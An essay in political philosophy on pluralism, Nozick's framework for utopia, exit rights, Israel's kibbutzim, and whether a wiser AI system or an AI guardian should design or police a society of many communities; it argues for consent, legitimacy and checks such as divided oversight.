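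But liberty is one of those goods, so if no value always takes priority over the rest, liberty doesn't either. A community might prefer piety or obedience to liberty, and a pluralist would have trouble explaining what mistake it had made. The British philosopher John Gray concludes that pluralism is true, so liberals should stop claiming that their system is right for everyone. Boutland (2017), in *Liberalism and Pluralism*, lists Robert Talisse and Matthew Moore among the other critics who think that basing liberalism on pluralism leads to contradiction. Crowder has narrowed his claim, and since 2019 has held that pluralism justifies liberalism only in modern conditions.

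The critics seem to be right that a pluralist who wants to defend liberty needs a further premise about why people should make their own choices. Pluralism still matters, because it means planners can no longer use the excuse Berlin attacked, that their plan is the best way for anyone to live. They must give a resident another reason, and sometimes they have a good one. For example, drivers need a common side of the road even if neither side is better, and Singapore's housing quotas address a pattern that individual buyers can't prevent.

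A pluralist can also accept a community choosing one way of life for itself. The Hutterites gave up private property, and one can respect that choice without thinking it best for everyone. But a community's choice is rarely unanimous. If 100 people out of 150 vote for shared property, the other 50 lose something of real value, and a pluralist can't tell them they were wrong to want it.

Central design could serve pluralism. The planners of the invented city might make 2,000 of the communities religious, 2,000 artistic and 2,000 devoted to sport, and then assign each resident to one. The city would contain more ways of life than most cities do, and Berlin's argument against a single ideal would not apply to it. Most people would still object because somebody else had chosen for them, but that objection is about who decides and needs a separate argument.

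### If welfare is the only measure

Utilitarians deny that there are many basic values. In their view, liberty, equality and belonging matter only because they make people's lives go better, so a planner comparing two designs should ask which would give people better lives. Governments already make such comparisons. A council that spends its last million on wheelchair ramps instead of a theatre has treated the ramps as worth more.

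Utilitarians can also explain why hard choices leave people with a sense of loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate. She may clearly prefer the two scoops and still feel that she has missed something the extra scoop can't replace. Regret is therefore poor evidence that two goods have no common measure.

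A pluralist will ask what welfare consists of. If it includes both pleasant feelings and real friendship, the planner still has to weigh them against each other without a common scale. If it consists of pleasure alone, the planner needs only one scale, but should then be willing to replace someone's friends with chatbots whenever that person would enjoy the chatbots more.

Even if utilitarians are right that welfare is the only measure of value, the best social order may include more than one design. Suppose half the residents would have a welfare of 8 under design A and 4 under design B, and the other half the reverse. Giving everyone the same design produces an average of 6, while giving each half the design that suits it produces 8. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill wanted people to try different "experiments of living". But unlike Berlin, a utilitarian planner would assign people to designs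 without consulting them if this raised total welfare.

### A wiser mind

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist can be a pluralist, but many realists have hoped to discover one right way to live. Berlin quotes the nineteenth-century French philosopher Auguste Comte, who asked why we should allow free thinking in morals or politics if we don't allow it in chemistry. Today someone might similarly ask why people should be free to live by a worse social order if an AI system much wiser than any human had discovered the right one.

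If residents say that a centrally designed social order horrifies them, that may not show that the order is bad. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky says he thinks Benjamin Franklin, brought to the early twenty-first century, would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. People who saw a much better future might feel the same, partly because it had abandoned things they valued.

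People's discomfort with a proposed social order might be only weak evidence against it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one proposed order in ten would be an improvement, and that people would find 80% of the improvements disturbing, compared with 95% of the other proposals. Learning that an order disturbs people would then lower the chance that it is an improvement from 10% to about 8.6%.

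Yudkowsky also warns against the opposite mistake of treating shock as a sign that an idea is right, since most possible changes would make things worse. Attraction can mislead people too. He once designed a fictional world full of things that offended him, such as a ban on discussing science in public, and became so drawn to it that he began to wonder whether getting rid of textbooks would be a good idea.

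Horror at a particular act deserves more weight than unease about a strange society. Berlin thought that people's horror at governments that torture prisoners or order children to denounce their parents came from recognising limits that no ruler may cross. Horror is still an imperfect guide, since people in the sixteenth century enjoyed watching a cat burn, as Yudkowsky notes. But residents who can say exactly what horrifies them have given the planner a specific objection to answer.

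### Error, autonomy and legitimacy

A better reply to Comte begins with the possibility of error. Chemists do allow free thinking, in that anyone may dispute a result and repeat the experiment. A claim about how people should live is much harder to test, because people would have to judge the outcome by the values in dispute. Residents also couldn't follow all the reasoning of a mind far wiser than theirs. A long record of being right on questions they could check would be some evidence in its favour. However, a system can be excellent at medicine and engineering and still have learned the wrong values from its training.

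This is a reason for caution, and it would weaken as the evidence improved. A realist could fairly point out that people take medicines they don't understand. The other two objections would remain even if everyone knew the system was right.

One of them concerns autonomy, a person's ability to direct her own life. Berlin thought paternalism insults people by treating them as less than fully human, even when the ruler is kind. He observed that people sometimes prefer harsh government by members of their own group to good government by outsiders, because their own group recognises them as equals.

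Paternalists often reply that they are giving people what they really want. Berlin traces how this argument can be extended from one person to a whole society. Mill accepted that one may stop a man from crossing a bridge that is about to collapse, if there is no time to warn him, because he surely doesn't want to fall into the water. The German philosopher Fichte used similar reasoning to argue that the state could force uneducated people to do what they would want if they were rational. But the man on the bridge would agree as soon as he heard the facts. A wise AI system would usually have time to explain, and if people heard the explanation and still refused, it could no longer assume that they agreed.

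Berlin accepted more limits on autonomy than his admirers sometimes suggest. In a 1962 television interview, which appears in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he said that people need goods such as security, peace and culture, and that this can justify controlling them whether they want those goods or not. If an AI system had a way to prevent a famine, there would be a strong case for letting it override a few objections, but a much weaker case for letting it tell people whom to live with.

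The remaining objection is about legitimacy, the right to rule. A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but that doesn't entitle her to operate on an adult who refuses. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should be in charge because they know best.

A realist can find a good answer in Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by relying on their own judgement. Pilots obey air traffic control for this reason, and a wiser mind might pass the same test in many areas of life. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Marriage, religion and the choice of a community are plausible examples.

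The three objections call for different remedies. A long public record of success would ease the worry about error, but it would not give the system a right to rule. A fair vote could give a plan some legitimacy, though 51% of the city might then impose it on the other 49%. If everyone joined a community freely, most of the worries about autonomy and legitimacy would disappear, but the plan could still be a mistake, so members would need a way to leave.

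## Leaving room for many kinds of community

The right to leave a community is little use to someone with nowhere else to go. A city that wanted its residents' consent would therefore need more than one kind of community and a way for people to move between them. Several writers now ask what rules would let many designs exist side by side, instead of looking for the best one.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

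In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) starts from a thought experiment in which anyone can create a world by imagining it, and the people in that world can do the same. If a man imagines a world where everyone else serves him, the others will imagine a better one and leave. A world lasts only if none of its members can imagine another lasting world that they would prefer. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, explains that Nozick counts every such lasting world as a utopia. People want different things, so there would be many utopias.

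Outside the thought experiment, people have to found communities or join existing ones. Nozick's "framework" is the set of rules for doing this. A community could ban private property or require daily prayer, but it could not force anyone to join. Members could leave, although they might first have to meet their commitments. A central authority would mainly stop communities from attacking each other. Nozick thought this amounted to a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else.

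Nozick's case for variety resembles Hayek's case against planning. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes how he lists people as different as Elizabeth Taylor and Bertrand Russell to make readers doubt that one community could suit them all. He also pictures cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time, and asks whether our reasons for smiling at them apply to us too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he thinks we know too little to design even a range of communities with something for everyone. He would rather let people try many communities and leave the ones they dislike.

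Even if there is one best way to live, people might have to try many communities to find it, as Bader notes. But communities survive this process by attracting and keeping members, which they could do by offering a good life or by being entertaining and hard to give up.

### Archipelagos and viatopia

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas makes freedom of association the basic principle of a free society. In *The liberal archipelago* (2003), he compares such a society to a sea and its associations to islands, some of them not liberal at all. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, says that most recent liberal writers would give minority groups special rights but expect them to treat their own members liberally. Kukathas would instead give groups no special rights but let them run themselves as strictly as they liked, and members who objected could leave. Norton points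 out that this freedom is valuable even to people who have no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their beliefs.

The American blogger Scott Alexander developed a similar idea in more detail in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), published on Slate Star Codex. In the essay, a wizard discovers a chain of empty islands and offers a ship to any group large enough to settle one. A shared government, UniGov, prevents wars and stops islands from polluting each other. It lets each community decide how much outside media to admit, and it flies out anyone who wants to leave for free. Alexander treats this as a pure case to compare with the real world, where there are no empty islands to settle.

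In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a more tentative aim, viatopia, which is a state of society from which people could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. A society could reduce the risk of catastrophe, keep its options open and help people think about their values before it settles on which future to pursue. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) treats viatopia as a broader idea that includes Nozick's, since MacAskill wants many moral views to flourish.

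MacAskill thinks that Popper's piecemeal approach gives too little guidance when many large problems arrive at once. For example, people can't use it to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for reflection. Viatopia may not settle this either, because MacAskill's provisional list of its aims includes both material abundance and very low risk. A follower of Berlin could also doubt that possible futures have a ranking for people to discover. MacAskill could fairly reply that a society with its options open would have time to find out whether they do.

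### What happened to the kibbutzim

Israel's kibbutzim show how designed communities can fare when members are free to leave. Settlers founded the first in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* (Abramitzky, 2011) describes founders who hoped to create a "new human being" who cared more about the group than about himself. Members shared income equally, owned no private property and ate in communal dining halls, and their children lived in separate houses.

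A century after the first kibbutz was founded, there were 268 of them with about 120,000 members. They lasted even though an economist would expect such communities to have three problems. Their most productive members could earn more elsewhere, people with poor prospects would be keen to join, and members who received the same income however hard they worked might stop trying.

Even so, the problems were real. In *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, Abramitzky (2004) followed individuals between the 1983 and 1995 censuses. People who left a kibbutz for the city tended to have better earning prospects than those who stayed, and people who joined one tended to have worse prospects than those who didn't. The Bank of Israel's *Review of: The Mystery of the Kibbutz* advises caution in applying results from these 12 years to the whole history of the kibbutzim.

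The kibbutzim limited the damage partly by making it expensive to leave. Members who left could take their skills but not their house or their share of the swimming pool, as Abramitzky put it in Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*. Newcomers also had to get through long trial periods.

An invented example shows why the cost of leaving mattered. Five members of a kibbutz each produce goods worth 120 a year and five produce 60, so an equal share is 90. A productive member who could earn 120 in the city gives up 30 by staying. If the house and the other benefits of membership are worth 35 a year to her, she stays, but if a crisis reduces them to 20, she leaves. More generally, suppose the kibbutz pools a fraction *t* of everyone's earnings. A member who earns *w*, when the average is $\bar w$, will stay as long as

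$$t\,(w-\bar w) \le v$$

where *v* is the value of everything she would lose by leaving, including her friends. When *v* falls to 20, the kibbutz can pool at most two thirds of earnings without losing her. The less productive members then receive 80 instead of 90. That is still better than the 60 they would have if all five productive members left.

Israel's kibbutzim lost members after the late 1980s. Many had borrowed heavily and got into financial trouble, the country's new technology companies offered skilled people higher pay, and belief in socialism was fading. Membership fell from about 125,000 in 1990 to 115,000 in 2000. Most kibbutzim then changed their rules. By 2004 only about 15% still shared everything equally, while the majority let members keep part of their earnings and pooled the rest as a safety net.

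The crisis hurt some kibbutzim much more than others, and *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2008) used these differences to study what helped kibbutzim keep their members and continue sharing equally. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. Ideology also helped, since kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep full equal sharing.

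Because members were free to leave, the kibbutzim had a way to correct mistakes that Tanzania's villages lacked. When skilled people left, the others could see that the design was failing and change it, and most communities survived the change. However, people who stayed did not necessarily prefer life there. Bader argues that a community isn't a utopia in Nozick's sense if its members stay only because leaving is too hard, and the kibbutzim had deliberately made leaving harder.

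They also had a good reason to raise it. Equal sharing insures people against illness and bad luck, but this insurance collapses if members can leave as soon as they learn that they are lucky.

Nozick noted in 1978 that only about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live in a kibbutz, and suggested that socialists are tempted to impose their ideal because too few people would volunteer for it. The true share may have been lower, since Abramitzky's figures show it falling steadily from a little over 5% of the Jewish population in 1952. But the kibbutzim turned people away, so the number of members doesn't show how many people wanted to join. The Forward's *Why the Idea of an Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always a Myth* objects that they excluded unskilled people and Jews of non-European descent.

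### What it costs to leave

People rarely use the rights of exit they already have. Alexander points out that few Americans move to Canada, or even to another state, because they prefer its laws. Their homes, jobs, friends and relatives keep them where they are. Someone leaving a closed religious community may also have to learn a new language and start again without savings. In 1970 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that Hutterites expelled from their colony had no right to a share of its property.

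A community's beliefs can keep members from leaving even when nobody physically stops them. Slate Star Codex quotes an account of Romani law in which all outsiders are unclean because they don't know the rules of purity. A member who believes this has no tolerable place to go, so the threat of expulsion gives the group's court great power over her.

Several groups can also trap someone by using freedoms that each look harmless on their own. In an example from Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017), white residents form an association that shuns a family and any white person who refuses to join in. Each resident is only choosing whom to deal with, but the result resembles apartheid.

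Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience but think that the freedom to leave a community does not protect it well enough. A mother who has lost her faith, for example, may have to choose between pretending to believe and losing her children. A defender of Kukathas could answer that an outside authority with the power to reform her community would override the consciences of everyone there who still believes. This is a serious objection to rewriting a community's doctrine, but a weaker objection to giving the mother a fair hearing over her children.

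Members can also try to change a community from within. In *Exit Voice and Empire*, Constantin (2014) contrasts exit with "voice", which includes voting, complaining and persuading. Voice is slower and involves more conflict. The two can support each other, since a kibbutz had good reason to listen to an engineer who might leave. But it had less reason to listen to an elderly member whom no one would miss. And if the most dissatisfied people leave first, those who remain have fewer allies.

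A government could pay for removal vans, deposits and language lessons, though it couldn't replace a family. Bader thinks paying for these might require more than a minimal state. Making it cheaper to leave also reduces *v* in the kibbutz example, and with it the amount that members can share, so easy exit favours loose communities over those that depend on commitment. Members could promise to stay for a fixed period, and Nozick would hold them to such contracts. But Bader points out that someone whose contract keeps her in a community she now dislikes is no longer living in her utopia.

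### Children and poorer communities

Children don't choose the community they grow up in. Nozick wrote that they must learn about the alternatives but left open how, as Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* notes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until she is old enough to use them. *Foundation of Child’s Right to Open Future* quotes his warning that parents can violate these rights "in advance". For example, parents who never teach a girl to read limit the choices she will have at 18.

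UniGov would strictly regulate child-rearing and send a teacher to every island to tell children about the other islands and how to leave. This conflicts with Alexander's promise that communities may keep outside ideas out. Devout parents could also rightly object that a class presenting their faith as one option among many isn't neutral, but without such a class they would be making the choice for their children.

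The kibbutzim suggest that a strict upbringing need not prevent people from choosing for themselves later. They taught children socialist and Zionist values collectively, but at 18 the children went into the army and served alongside other Israelis. People who grew up there were less committed than the founders, and some left.

Wealth is harder to deal with. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, argues that for people who are old, sick or poor, the minimal state is closer to a nightmare than a dream. A rich community could refuse anyone likely to cost more than they contribute. Even the kibbutzim, whose central value was equality, screened applicants, so other communities presumably would too. The people they rejected would then gather in the communities with the least money to help them.

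Alexander's answer is a capital city that admits everyone, along with taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones. People who use one island's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper would also pay extra tax. These measures would probably help, but they go well beyond Nozick's minimal state. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas worries that even a minimal state's taxes could destroy communities that produce little surplus, which might include a monastery that grows only what it eats.

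### Who looks after the framework

Someone has to collect these taxes, protect people who want to leave and decide what counts as an attack. The framework is also a central design, because one body applies its rules to everyone. Bader observes that people could choose their community but not the framework around it.

Nozick knew that some people would never accept his framework because they wanted to force everyone into one kind of community. He called them "imperialistic" utopians, and replied that nobody can satisfy people who are unhappy unless others are unhappy too. That is a good answer to them, but it doesn't answer the monks who object to the tax or the parents who object to the class, because they want to control only their own community.

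Kukathas concludes that communities would do better without a state to guard them. A state that guarantees the right to leave has to decide what that right requires, which gives it a reason to inspect every community. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes that he doesn't reject every role for the state. But without any outside authority, nobody would enforce a woman's right to leave if her elders locked her in.

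The best defence of the framework is that a few central rules can leave most decisions to other people, but the rules tend to multiply. Alexander says that UniGov does very little, yet by the end of his essay it has an army, taxes, a capital city and a teacher for every child, and it would burn down a city that tried to stop someone from leaving. Each of these powers addresses a real problem, but a framework with enough power to protect individuals may also become able to control communities.

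### What AI could make easier

Finding somewhere better to live is part of the effort of moving. If the invented city allowed its 6,000 communities to differ, a resident who visited one a week would need about 115 years to see them all. Software could interview her and suggest ten. It could also help people found new communities. If one resident in 5,000 wanted to live in silence, there would be 180 of them, enough for a community, but they might never find each other without help. A language model could introduce them, draft their rules and do their accounts.

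Translation would also help. A newcomer who didn't speak the local language could follow a meeting from her first day, and communities with different languages could trade or settle disputes without sharing a culture. But good translation would do little for someone who can't bear to leave her mother, so leaving might remain rare even after AI had removed most of the paperwork.

AI could also make communities less independent. If they all relied on a few companies' models for advice, teaching and record-keeping, one software update could change all of them at once. Their members might come to write and think more alike, as chatbot users already do to some extent. A community could train a model on its own texts, but it would still depend on whoever supplied the original model and the computers.

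Ramsahoye's article describes two opposite dangers. If borders are open, one culture might use AI-written propaganda to absorb all the others. If they are closed, a community could use AI to screen every message from outside, and it might eventually shape its members so thoroughly that none of them wished to leave. Bader shows that Nozick's test would miss the second danger. The result depends only on whether people now want to live somewhere else, so a community that brainwashed its critics would pass.

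Ramsahoye proposes a virtual parliament, the Internet Government, in which AI representatives would speak for different cultures. It could give small communities a voice they couldn't otherwise have. But the AI agents in Flechtner's deliberation experiments began with far less varied opinions than members of real assemblies do, so communities would need to check what their representatives said and be able to replace them.

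### A parent or a tool

An AI system could also look after the framework itself. It wouldn't belong to any of the communities, and it could answer every request to leave. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further and described one possible economy in which AI systems decide what makes sense to reward and distribute resources to people accordingly. He stressed how uncertain he was about this.

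*All Watched Over* (2026), a post by an AI safety researcher on Windows on Theory, objects that such a system would be like a parent to humanity, and not very different from a benevolent dictator. The post contrasts this with the hopes of Californian computer hobbyists in the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap machines that would free people from large institutions. AI has gone the other way, because better models have needed more computing power and larger data centres. The researcher acknowledges this trend but denies that it forces people to accept central control. The post argues that no single party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence, and that a model's good character is no substitute for democracy.

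How much an AI parent would limit people depends partly on how it paid them. Communities could still live in very different ways if everyone received the same income without conditions. But if the payments depended on what the system approved of, people in every community would have a reason to behave in the same ways. Moving to another community would not remove that pressure, because they would still depend on the same system for their income.

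Safety is the best argument for central control. If every community had a very capable AI system, one might use it to build a weapon that threatened the others, and a guardian that waited for an attack could be too late. The researcher agrees that the risks are real, but points out that governments have often used real threats to take away freedom, as the United States did when it hunted for Soviet spies in the McCarthy period. That history is a good reason to demand evidence before giving a guardian more power. But it doesn't show how much damage a small group could do with a future AI system. If a small group could kill millions, the guardian would need to inspect what communities were building.

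The researcher would prefer checks and balances like those in the American constitution as a safeguard, but doesn't explain in the post how to apply them to AI. One way would be to divide the guardian's work. An AI system could take requests to leave and look for signs of weapons, while courts with judges from different communities decided what to do and a separate police force enforced their decisions. A second AI system from another company could check the first. This would be slower than relying on one wise manager, and two models trained on similar data might make the same mistake. But no system would both make an accusation and act on it, and a community that thought an accusation was false could appeal to someone other than its accuser.
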